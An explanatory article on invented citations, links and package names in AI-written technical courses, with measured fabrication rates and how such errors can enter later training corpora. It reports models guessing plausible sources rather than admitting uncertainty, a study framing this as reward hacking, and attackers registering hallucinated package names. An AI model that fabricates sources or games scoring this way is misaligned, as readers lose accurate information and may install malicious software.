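# Invented sources in AI-written technical courses and tutorials, and their spread into the data that trains AI models

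## How AI-written training material is made and why its sources can be invented

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. People use these programs to draft textbooks, online courses, software tutorials, documentation and lab guides. The drafts cite papers, books, web pages, commands and packages (named units of software that programmers install from public registries such as PyPI or npm). Some of these never existed as described, and a reference to one is called a fabricated reference. Such references are not rare in unedited output. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that the invented share of citations ranged from 11% to 57% across ten models.

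The word "training" is ambiguous in this subject because it can refer to people or to language models. Training material is text that teaches people a technical skill, while a model corpus is the body of text from which a language model learns. A tutorial written for students can also become part of a model corpus if a developer later collects it, along with millions of other pages, to build a new model.

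### Three ways to write a course

The simplest way to make a course or tutorial with AI is to use a single prompt. An author asks for, say, a ten-chapter introduction to database design with further reading at the end of each chapter, and the model writes the whole text, including the reading lists. Unless the program also searches for sources, the model generates those lists using only its parameters, the numbers set during training that determine its output.

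Other systems break the job into steps. *Instructional Agents* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several copies of a model take on different roles and together produce a syllabus, slides, lecture scripts and tests. The researchers tried it on five university courses, and teaching staff reviewed and refined the results before use. That review matters because a mistake in one step can carry into the next. If the syllabus step invents a textbook, the steps that write the slides and the quiz may reuse it as if it were real.

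A third way is to draft from documents. *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) describes a course on the theory of computation whose instructor gave an AI agent (a model that can run tools as well as write) the whole textbook as searchable text, along with the weekly schedule and earlier course materials. The agent could look up a definition in the book or search the web to check a claim in a proof. It also used "skills", which are named instructions for repeated tasks such as drafting a learning sheet. AI often writes the files that contain these instructions, called skill files, so they can also include invented package names and links.

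In practice, these methods are combined. With *LectūraAgents* (2026), a learner types a prompt and chooses some settings, including whether to use Wikipedia or Google for research. A team of agents then plans, researches, reviews and writes the lecture. It is hard to tell from the finished page whether a given reference came from the search or from the model's parameters.

### Easy to imitate, hard to recall

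A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters to make the text in the training corpus as probable as possible.

Predicting the next word well is a different goal from making true statements. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, illustrate this with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard is useful if it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that writes whole sentences like this, with a name, a place and a day, will mostly write falsehoods, however natural each word is.

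The same problem is more acute with citations. Their format is regular: surnames and initials, a year in brackets, a title, a journal, a volume and page numbers. A model encounters this format so often that it can hardly get it wrong. The content is harder to get right because no rule connects a paper's topic to the names of the people who wrote it. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the release year of *The Shining* as an example of this kind of arbitrary fact. A model has to learn it through repetition because it can't be worked out from a rule, as the answer to an arithmetic problem can.

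To separate the effects of form and content, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine open models without access to search generate 108,000 references on 50 computer science topics in eight citation styles. Style made no measurable difference. Switching from APA to IEEE, for instance, changed the error rate of any field, such as title or authors, by less than four percentage points. Accuracy differed greatly between fields. In lists of fifteen references, the strongest model got the title right 40% of the time and the authors only 13%. One plausible reason is that the topic narrows the options for a title but hardly constrains the list of authors. Accuracy was also highest for the first two references in a list and fell sharply after them, so long reading lists are likely to be less accurate.

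When a model fails to recall a real source, it often produces a chimeric reference, one assembled partly from pieces of real publications. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on a marketing technique called RFM analysis. One result was "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", by Chitturi, Raghunathan and others, in the *Journal of Direct, Data and Digital Marketing Practice*. This paper does not exist, but the journal does. Chitturi and Raghunathan are the surnames of real marketing researchers, though the initials are wrong, and the title of a well-known 2005 paper begins with "RFM and CLV". A reader who checks only one of these details may therefore believe the reference is real.

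How often recall fails depends on the model's size and on how much has been written about the topic. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and scored the answers for accuracy and relevance. Model size and the amount of literature accounted for about 60% of the variation in scores among the 16 models in the main analysis. A tenfold increase in parameters had roughly three times the effect of a tenfold increase in the literature. The largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million scholarly works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. The smallest models recalled nothing and filled in a template. One of them gave the same 1971 book by the political scientist Robert Dahl in eight of nine references, changing only the year.

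This is a correlation, and the researchers used a count of scholarly works as a stand-in for a corpus's contents because they could not inspect any model's corpus. Niimi's much smaller study found a similar pattern. Across 100 records, GPT-4.1 reproduced a paper's details nearly word for word once the paper had about 1,000 citations, and it did worse on recent techniques such as LoRA, a method for adapting a model with little compute, than on older, more popular subjects. This is a concern for technical courses because people want tutorials about new tools. However, all three experiments asked models for lists of scholarly papers rather than for a course, so the results are more likely to apply to a course's reading list than to its links and package names.

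### Why a well-trained model still makes things up

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a general account of why models produce plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations. One part covers pretraining and the other covers what comes after.

The first part ties writing to judging. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the corpus and half are false ones picked at random from all the plausible falsehoods. The task is to label each as valid or invalid. Any language model can take this test: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Write err_iiv for the share of labels it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and err for the share of false statements when the model generates text. In the simplest case, without prompts, the theorem is:

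err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, which is usually far smaller than |E|. The term δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the probability the model assigns to statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in real text.

Suppose the model labels a tenth of all falsehoods as valid. There are |E|/10 of these, each with a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of what the model generates. The opposite mistake is to give a true statement a probability below the 1/|E| threshold. If such statements account for a tenth of real text, a calibrated model must also put a tenth of its own probability on statements below the threshold. True statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, and the rest goes to falsehoods. Adding the two kinds of mistake together gives the factor of 2, because true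 and false statements each make up only half the test.

So a calibrated model that cannot distinguish true statements from false ones in some area will generate falsehoods in that area. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because if δ were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would make it a better predictor.

For arbitrary facts, the paper proves a lower bound based on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. The idea, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that if many of the things in a sample have turned up only once, there are probably many more that have not turned up at all.

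As an example with invented counts, suppose a corpus contains 100 million correct statements of the form "package X first came out on this day of the year". Of these, 80 million concern popular packages, each mentioned many times, and 20 million concern obscure packages mentioned once each, so the singleton rate is 20%. If users ask about packages in the same proportions, about one question in five will concern a package the corpus never mentioned, and the model will have no basis for choosing among the 365 days. The theorem subtracts two corrections from the 20%. The first is 2/364, about half a percentage point. The second is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of statements, or about 1.5 points here. A perfectly calibrated model will therefore be wrong at least about 18% of the time, and a companion result shows that a calibrated model need not be wrong much more than 20% of the time.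 With only 10,000 statements, the second correction would be 90 points, making the bound negative and therefore uninformative. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), an empirical study of an earlier version of this bound, treats the correction terms as negligible at realistic data sizes.

This argument does not by itself explain fabricated references, as Kalai and Vempala said in 2023. Publications tend to appear many times in a large corpus. Even a paper that nobody cites will be listed on its author's CV, on a university page and in several indexes. If only 1 million of the 100 million statements in the example were singletons, the 1% singleton rate would be smaller than the corrections, and the bound would not imply any errors. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as another cause, since a model's parameters have to encode a great deal besides bibliographies. The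 results of Smith and colleagues fit that suggestion, because larger models recall more and cover more of the rarely cited literature. The singleton argument may apply better to other sources that tutorials cite, such as forum answers and small projects' documentation pages. Their addresses could easily appear only once or never, though nobody seems to have counted how often they do.

The second part of the argument concerns post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can answer "I don't know". The problem is the tests developers use to compare models. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. When "I don't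 know" earns nothing, an answer with a 10% chance of being right still earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always scores better on average. They propose that each question state a confidence target instead. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, and the same guess would lose eight points on average.

The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only what a model tuned to these tests ought to do, not that the tests caused the behaviour in any particular model. The same pressure is directly visible in course writing. An outline with a slot for "five further readings" leaves no natural place for "I know of two". Similarly, Niimi's prompt let the model leave a doubtful field blank, but it required five papers and allowed no explanation, which he thought effectively ruled out "I don't know".

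### What retrieval changes

Retrieval means fetching outside documents and adding them to the model's input before it writes. The model can then copy an author's name from a retrieved document, so the paper's rarity matters much less. Kalai and Vempala note that consulting a database of facts makes sense even if it is built entirely from the model's own training corpus, because a database is not limited by capacity in the same way.

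Search works best over a closed collection. Tay (2025), a librarian, writes in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that academic search tools such as Elicit and Scopus AI have largely solved the problem of non-existent papers. They search curated databases, and a program can insert the citation from the database so that the model never composes it. The open web is harder. *GhostCite* (2026) found no consistent effect of online search on invented citations across the models it tested. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked links from ten systems, most of them equipped with search, and found that 3% to 13% were dead and had no record in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages. The archive is incomplete, but most of those links probably never worked. For four of the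 systems, every dead link was missing from the archive. If those systems had been copying addresses from an ordinary search index, at least a few of their dead links would probably have led to pages that once existed.

A model with search can still write a link from its parameters, and it is again prone to guessing when a search finds nothing. Search results can also seem to confirm an invented source. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find a paper that does not exist but had 43 citations in Google Scholar. Its answer described the paper as real and pointed to a web page that only cited it. Some of the papers citing this nonexistent work are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT came out, so a person may well have made the original error. Even when a source is real, retrieval does not guarantee that it supports the sentence it is attached to, which is a separate fault from fabrication.

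### From a draft to a later model

Tay's phantom paper suggests how far an invented source can spread. The author of a course publishes a draft without checking the reading list, and other writers, or other models with web search, copy the invented reference into their own pages. A web crawl, an automated copy of large parts of the public web, may then collect some of those pages; Common Crawl is the best-known open one. Developers filter such crawls and build a training corpus from what remains. A later model trained on this corpus could then repeat the reference from the text instead of inventing it again. This process can fail at any step, because an editor deletes the entry, the crawler misses the page, a filter discards it, or the reference appears too rarely for the model to learn it. Tay thinks rarity is usually what keeps models from learning old human errors, which make up a tiny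 fraction of any corpus, but knows of no study that has tested this. If recall depends on repetition as much as the experiments on real papers suggest, whether a model repeats an invented reference will depend far more on the number of copies than on the original mistake.

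## Deciding whether a reference is fabricated

Before counting the copies of an invented reference, researchers have to decide whether it is invented. A failed search does not prove that it is, because the work may be real but obscure, its page may have gone offline, or the search itself may have malfunctioned. Asking these four questions in order resolves most cases.

1. Does the cited thing exist now? Look for the thing itself (the article on the publisher's site, the page at its address, the package in its registry), because a mention of it somewhere else proves little.
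2. If something turns up, are the details right? Compare the title, authors, venue, year and identifier, which is a code such as a DOI that points to one work. One or two slips that leave the intended work recognisable make the reference a real work with wrong details. A reference that mixes fields from different works, or attaches invented fields to a real one, is chimeric and therefore fabricated.
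3. If nothing turns up, did it exist once? An archived copy or an earlier version makes it a dead link. If it is missing from the very place where it would have to be, such as the journal issue in the entry, it is fabricated. If the search cannot rule out a real source, the reference is only unmatched. It may still turn out to be real but not indexed, meaning that it exists outside the databases that checkers usually search.
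4. If it is real, does it support the claim? A flawless entry can still point to a work that doesn't.

### When a wrong detail becomes an invention

The second question causes the most trouble. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) re-audited the references in 50 survey papers on language models and found 13 fabricated ones, nine of them chimeric.

One of the nine entries cites a paper that doesn't exist, "REPE: Representation and Prediction-Level Alignment for Multilingual Intent Detection and Slot Filling", by Zhang, Chen and Zhao, in the proceedings of EMNLP 2024, a conference on language processing. REPE is real, but Zhu, Cheng and four colleagues published it at a different conference, under the title "Code-Switching Can be Better Aligners". The DOI in the false entry has the right form and prefix for EMNLP's publisher. A reader who recognises the acronym, the conference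 and the look of the DOI has reason to believe the entry is real.

Another entry cites Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper by Madaan and colleagues, with an invented list of authors and the words "with GPT-4" added to the title. It gives the paper's correct number on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers. A program that checks only whether the number belongs to some paper will therefore accept the entry. A program that also compares titles may accept it too, because the titles are so similar. Comparing the author list with the real paper's reveals the fabrication.

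An identifier can also lead to an unrelated work. Ansari (2026) calls this identifier hijacking in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, which classifies 100 fabricated citations from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. For example, the arXiv number given for "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL" opens a real paper with a different title and authors. Anyone who clicks the link and sees a real paper may not check that it matches the citation.

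Real papers are also sometimes cited with faulty DOIs. Morley's *The fake citation landscape* gives the example of a trial of tooth-bleaching treatment, and lists typing errors, faulty text extraction and obsolete codes among the possible causes. The digital library of ACM, a computing society, also displays codes beginning with 10.5555 as if they were DOIs, but İlter notes that they have no entry in the DOI system and never resolve. A broken identifier is therefore weak evidence that a reference is fabricated, and a working one supports the reference only if it leads to a record with the same title and authors.

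Checkers disagree about how many errors a citation can contain and still count as real. İlter counts a citation of a well-known paper by Rafailov and colleagues as real because it still points to that paper, even though the title is altered and the lead author's first name is wrong. *CiteAudit* (2026) is stricter and counts a citation as a hallucination if its title has no match in authoritative databases or its author list doesn't fit the record. Morley shows a citation of an article on human fat cells that gives the right title, journal and pages but lists three authors from a 2007 paper on a different subject. By the rule above, this citation is chimeric, though a reader could still use it to find the article.

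These choices greatly change the results. Of the citations that *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* counted as hallucinated, 58% were classed as "probable real", 31% as near misses and 6% as outright fabrications. Ansari classed 66 of the 100 NeurIPS citations as total fabrications. The samples differ, since the first came straight from models and the second had passed peer review, but the definitions differ too. Ansari defines a total fabrication as having no overlap with any real work, yet includes some entries with real arXiv numbers, which would be chimeric under the scheme here. If checkers record which fields were wrong as well as the label, others can reclassify the citations under different definitions.

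### Missing, vanished or unlisted

A link that fails today may have worked when the author wrote the course, so Rao and colleagues look for a copy in the Wayback Machine to separate dead links from invented ones. Only a plain "not found" response is a good reason to check the archive, because pages that fail in other ways are usually live or blocked. Many sites refuse automated visitors with an "access forbidden" response, and when the researchers opened a sample of such pages in a real browser, 99.7% were live. Among addresses with other unclear responses, 89% were live or blocked.

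An archived copy is strong evidence that a page existed, but someone should open it, because the archive sometimes saves error pages as content. A missing copy is weaker evidence that a page never existed, because the archive's crawler may not have visited it. Rao and colleagues call their count of invented links a lower bound, although real pages that the archive missed would inflate it. For a single link, a missing copy supports "probably invented" at most, unless the site's owner or version history can show whether the page existed.

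For papers, the equivalent problem is that databases often lack workshop papers, theses and technical reports. İlter found 19 real works that the automated searches had missed. A journal article is easier to rule out because it has to appear in a particular issue. Morley recommends checking the journal's own page for that volume and issue, but is cautious about translated titles and journals that are hard to access. One of his examples is "Momentum-space topology in materials", supposedly by Holder and others in *Nature Communications*. Tobias Holder has published there on related topics, but the journal has no such paper.

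Google Scholar, Google's search engine for academic work, creates entries marked "[CITATION]" for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. These works may be real or fake. Tay points out that his own blog posts have such entries, and the phantom paper with 43 citations had one too. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accepts a reference as valid if Google Scholar shows several papers citing the same title, so that phantom could well pass. The rule suits a large count of fabricated references that is meant to err on the low side, but it is too lenient for judging a single reference.

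### Packages, commands and functions

The same outcomes apply to the software that a technical course tells people to use.

| Outcome | For a package, command, function or option |
|---|---|
| Fabricated | No version of the software, or of the registry, ever had it |
| Chimeric | An invented name that combines parts of real ones |
| Real, wrong details | The thing exists, but the entry has the wrong registry or spelling |
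| Dead link | Maintainers have removed or renamed it |
| Real but not indexed | It works, but the documentation omits it |
| Real, not supporting the claim | It exists but does something else |

A syntax error in code, such as a missing bracket, is not a fabricated reference because it doesn't point to anything outside the program. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, likewise count nonexistent libraries, functions and parameters as library hallucinations but leave out syntax errors.

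Correct Python code can look fabricated because, as Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* explains, the name a programmer installs and the name a program loads can differ. The image library Pillow installs as `Pillow` but loads as `PIL`, because it began as an offshoot of an older library called PIL and kept that import name so that users could switch easily. A tutorial that gives `pip install Pillow` and then `import PIL` is therefore correct. A checker that looks up every imported name on PyPI will report some real packages as invented. In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026), the only apparent inventions in 1,134 code samples written for realistic tasks were `cv2` and `dateutil`, which are the import names of `opencv-python` and `python-dateutil`.

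An install command is different because it fetches whatever package has that exact name. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, therefore clears a name that appears only in import statements if it maps to a real package, but still treats it as suspect if it ever appears after `pip install`. Even if a package exists under the name, it may not be legitimate. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) considers an attacker who registers a package called `cv2`. The lookup then succeeds, much as it does for the Self-Refine number, and only the package's other details, such as its maintainers and its link to source code, can raise doubts.

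The result of a lookup also depends on its date. Churilov found that about 1% of the names that models had invented gained a real package within six months, so a name that was invented when a tutorial came out can resolve later. His test is whether the package existed when the model wrote the name. He counts a name as absent only if two separate services both return "not found" twice, at least 12 hours apart, and he counts any other failure as unknown. At least 23 names that the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries later removed, which makes them dead links rather than fabrications.

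A package name also has to exist in the right registry. *PackMonitor* (2026) counts a real package name as a hallucination if it comes from an incompatible ecosystem. Package names can also be chimeric. The invented npm name `react-codeshift`, for example, blends the names of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

When checking whether a function is real, the library version matters most. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers with the release histories of three Python libraries. It distinguishes functions that no tracked version contained, functions that exist only in another version, and functions that are real but wrong for the task. Even official documentation has gaps. For example, `torch.Size` was in PyTorch from its earliest releases but did not appear in the documentation until July 2024. Parameters are even harder to check, because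 some functions accept options that their published signatures don't list.

Command options are also added and removed over time. Anthropic's *CLI reference* for Claude Code, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, lists `--enable-auto-mode` as removed in version 2.1.111, so an older tutorial that uses it is out of date rather than invented. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) also notes that the program's help text deliberately leaves out a few working options while their features are in preview.

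Configuration files complicate the decision because people legitimately make up names in them. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) examined code for Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud services from text files, and found arguments that are not in the cloud provider's specification. A likely cause is that public Terraform code contains many modules whose authors chose their own argument names. A model can then use one of these names outside the project that defined it, where the name doesn't exist.

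### Existence is not support

A database lookup can expose an invented work, but someone has to read the source to catch what Tay calls "citation unfaithfulness", where a real work does not support the claim it is cited for.

Checking that a source exists may not reveal that a claim citing it is wrong. For example, an AI agent wrote that Helm 4, a tool for installing applications on clusters of computers, uses a feature called Server-Side Apply by default when installing or upgrading. The feature is real, and it is the default for new installations, but applications first installed with Helm 3 keep the old method unless the user switches. If a course made the agent's claim and linked to Helm's own documentation, a check would confirm that the link works and that the page and feature exist, but the claim would still mislead anyone upgrading one of those older applications.

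In *DoGBench*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,267 documentation edits by AI agents. They found fabricated content, such as invented classes or command options, in 6.1% of the edits, and technical inaccuracies, mostly false descriptions of real features, in 36.6%. The agents had access to the software's source code, which probably reduced fabrication, so the gap between the two rates may be smaller in a course that a model drafts from memory.

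### Why a fabricated reference does not prove AI authorship

People were citing nonexistent works long before language models, as *GhostCite* notes from early studies of citation errors. Tay lists some ordinary causes, such as misremembering a title, merging two similar papers into one, or copying another author's typing error.

Zhao and colleagues had to allow for this when they checked 111 million references in scientific papers. The share they could not match was fairly steady until late 2022 and rose sharply in 2023. They attribute only the excess over the earlier level to language models. The rise is good evidence that AI produced many of the recent fabrications, but it doesn't show which ones, and they do not label any single reference as AI-made.

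Details within an entry can make fabrication by a model seem more or less likely. İlter found the same two invented co-authors on two different entries, and, in another survey, generic pairs of names such as "Smith, George; Huang, Lisa". Independent human errors are unlikely to produce either pattern. But some errors that look like a model's work have other causes. One entry credits a *Nature* feature by Stokel-Walker and Van Noorden to "Jo, A.", which resembles the name of the feature's illustrator, Paweł Jońca, and probably came from automatically collected metadata. Ansari treats an entry by "Firstname Lastname" as a model's failure to fill in a template, but a person in a hurry can make the same mistake.

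The same caution applies to Ansari's case of "Neuralrgb-d", an invented paper cited in both a NeurIPS paper and an earlier preprint, whose authors later corrected the reference. Ansari infers that a model learned the false entry during training. But the NeurIPS authors could have copied it from the preprint, or a model with web search could have found it there. Choosing between these explanations would require drafts, prompts or editing histories, which a published reference list doesn't include.

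## Measuring how often models invent citations, links and package names

To measure how often models invent references, researchers give a model a fixed set of prompts, collect every citation, link or package name in its answers, and count how many don't exist. The raw rate is the share of references that are fabricated before anyone edits the text. Researchers use new answers instead of published reference lists because it's rarely clear from a published list whether a person or a model invented an entry.

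The main studies tested models on writing lists of papers, literature reviews, research reports and code, all of which a course may contain, but none tested them on writing a whole course. As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published rates for models released since the summer. The newest models with measured rates of invented citations came out in May 2026.

### Citations

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* tested ten small and mid-sized models without access to search. The prompts covered 101 topics in four fields. For each prompt, the models were told to list at least eight papers and to cite only papers they were confident existed. A program looked for each of the 69,557 citations in three scholarly databases and scored the best match from 0 to 100, mostly on the title. Citations scoring below 80 counted as hallucinated. By that rule, the hallucination rate was 42% overall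 and ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The rule is probably too strict. When a model with web search checked 75 of the citations that scored between 65 and 79, it judged 71 real. With a cut-off of 65, the overall rate falls to 17% and the range to 9.3–23.8%. Kimi K2.5 drops from sixth place to last in the ranking, and GPT-5-nano from second to fifth. The lower figures are probably closer to the truth, although a looser cut-off can also let through invented references that borrow most of a real title.

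A harder task produced higher rates. For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers. They asked models without web search to supply the missing reference, including its authors, journal, year and an identifier. The models were released between March 2023 and May 2026. The researchers searched four indexes for each title and reviewed possible matches by hand. Of 24,518 responses, 55% gave a title that matched no paper. For the five models first released in 2026, the share was 35%.

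One possible reason for the higher rates is that a model has fewer suitable papers to choose from when asked for the source of a particular passage than when asked for eight papers on a topic. The passages may also have been unusually hard to source, since 50 of the 69 had appeared in print with an invented reference.

The count also leaves out many chimeric references. Topaz and colleagues call a reference verifiable if its title and identifier lead to the same real paper, even if the listed authors are wrong. Only 52% of the verifiable references had a correct author list. In most of the others, the model gave the right first author and made up the co-authors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced verifiable references about equally often (78% and 77% of responses), but Opus got the authors right in 79% of them and Sonnet in only 29%. If the study counted references with invented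 co-authors as chimeric, Sonnet's fabrication rate would be far higher than the reported 13%.

Comparisons with older work are rough because the prompts and rules differ. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write student-style papers on 42 topics. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Newer models do not always fabricate fewer citations. With the looser cut-off in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, the rate fell from 16.7% for GPT-4o-mini to 9.3% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 19.2% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 22.8% for Haiku 4.5.

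### Web links

Rao and colleagues measured invented links in ten systems' answers to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. The rates ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, a deep research agent, which searches in several steps and then writes a long report.

The paper reports that deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. But there were only two agents, and Gemini's supplied 11,309 of their 15,430 links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, less than six of the eight ordinary systems. The choice of product therefore seems to matter more than whether it is an agent or uses ordinary search. Some of the other rates come from small samples. GPT-4.1 gave only 336 links, so the 95% confidence interval around its 5.4% rate runs from 3.0% to 7.7%.

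All these rates may be somewhat too high because the researchers counted timeouts and most error responses as dead links, and the Wayback Machine lacks copies of some real pages.

They also asked three newer models with search 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields. Of the 168,021 links in the answers, 8.2% were dead: 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper does not separate invented links from pages that have since disappeared, so the share of invented links is probably lower. Claude's share of dead links was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

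### Package names

The usual baseline for invented package names comes from *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. Only 7% of the outputs contained an install command, so they also asked each model which packages its code needed and which packages the task would require. They compared the resulting 2.23 million names with the full PyPI and npm package lists from January 2024. On average, the commercial models, all versions of GPT, invented 5.2% of the names they gave, and the open models invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

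Churilov repeated the experiment on five newer models in April 2026. He reused the original prompts, which are split evenly between Python and JavaScript. About half are questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. Each model answered each prompt once, which gave 199,840 answers after five answers went missing. A program then extracted package names from install commands and import statements, and Churilov checked them against the live registries in November 2026.

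| Model | Invented share of all mentions (%) | Python mentions (%) | JavaScript mentions (%) | Answers with an invented name (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 2.34 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 2.75 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 3.39 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 2.66 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 5.95 | 2.67 | 2.15 | 31.5 |

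The five models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, about the same rate as the best commercial models of 2024. The differences between Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini could be due to chance. The comparison with 2024 is approximate because Spracklen and colleagues got most names by asking for a list of packages, while Churilov took them from the answers. A request for a list may lead a model to name packages that its code never uses.

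DeepSeek V3.2 is the only open model of the five, and its rate is close to those of the commercial ones, but a gap may remain for small open models, which people can run on their own computers. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, including some with fewer than two billion parameters, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended did not exist. One model with 1.5 billion parameters invented nearly half of its package names. In *Names Can Hurt*, a classifier flagged 21.7% of the package names from locally run coding models, but only half of the flagged names were missing from PyPI, so about 11% of the packages did not exist.

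All five models Churilov tested invented Python package names at a higher rate than JavaScript ones. Spracklen and colleagues had found the opposite, with averages of 15.8% for Python and 21.3% for JavaScript. Churilov suggests that Python's varied naming habits give a model more ways to form a plausible wrong name. His method may also contribute to the difference. The table he used to match Python's import names to packages covers only about 1,157 common cases, so he may have counted some rarer import names as inventions.

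All five models invented the same 104 package names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These make up 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but 42% of the 6,363 mentions of invented names. Just over half differ by one character from the name of a registered package. Churilov suggests that the models may have learned some of these names from the same tutorials and forum posts, which call a package by an informal name or by its import name, but he did not test this. If he is right, loose wording in a tutorial can lead several companies' models to give the same wrong install command.

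### Obscure subjects

Models invent more citations when less has been written about a subject. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, compared three mental disorders with differing amounts of published research. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o for two literature reviews on each disorder, with at least 20 citations per review, and checked all 176 citations by hand. GPT-4o fabricated 4 of 68 citations (6%) for major depression, 17 of 60 (28%) for binge eating disorder and 14 of 48 (29%) for body dysmorphic disorder, the least studied of the three.

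A narrower question did not always produce a larger share of fabricated citations. For binge eating disorder, the share rose from 6 of 36 in a general review to 11 of 24 in a review of digital treatments, but for body dysmorphic disorder it fell from 10 of 31 to 4 of 17. Each combination of disorder and question had only one review, so a single unusually bad answer could have shifted any of these figures.

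Technical fields differ in a similar way. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports that, by its strict rule, models invented 27% of citations on language processing and AI but 50% of those on structural engineering, which publishes mostly in subscription journals. All ten models also invented a larger share of citations when the prompt asked for recent advances than when it asked for the most influential papers, by 12 to 24 percentage points. The direction of this difference is more trustworthy than its size, because the combined rates are 74% for recent advances and 55% for influential papers, and the paper doesn't explain how both can be above the overall rate of 42%.

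Models also invent package names more often when prompts involve newer packages. Spracklen and colleagues separated prompts about topics and packages that were popular in 2023 from prompts about older ones, and every model they tested on Python had a higher rate on the 2023 set. They attributed this partly to training data that ended too early. Churilov's results suggest there is another cause, because the five models he tested came out between October 2025 and March 2026 and all still did worse on the 2023 prompts. A simple explanation is that the web still has fewer pages about those packages, though neither study counted them. If so, an AI-written tutorial on a niche library is still at risk of including invented package names long after the library has entered the training data.

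### Prompts that ask for sources

The wording of a request can change how often the same model invents citations on the same subject. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, medicine and other academic subjects to twelve versions of older open models. The nine versions that had been through post-training fabricated at least one citation in 34% of their answers when given only the question, and in 74% when the prompt also asked for at least two academic citations.

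Longer answers have more room for citations, so Naboulsi also tried a prompt that asked for at least three detailed paragraphs but didn't mention sources. The rate was 45%, so length accounts for only part of the rise. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the 74% includes a correction for citations that the automated checker had wrongly accepted as real. Without the correction, the figure is 57%, still well above the others.

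Across all twelve versions, the request for citations raised the share of answers with a fabricated citation from 16% to 45% even on questions about well-known works, where good sources were easy to find. Perhaps this happened because some questions had only one obvious source and the prompt required two.

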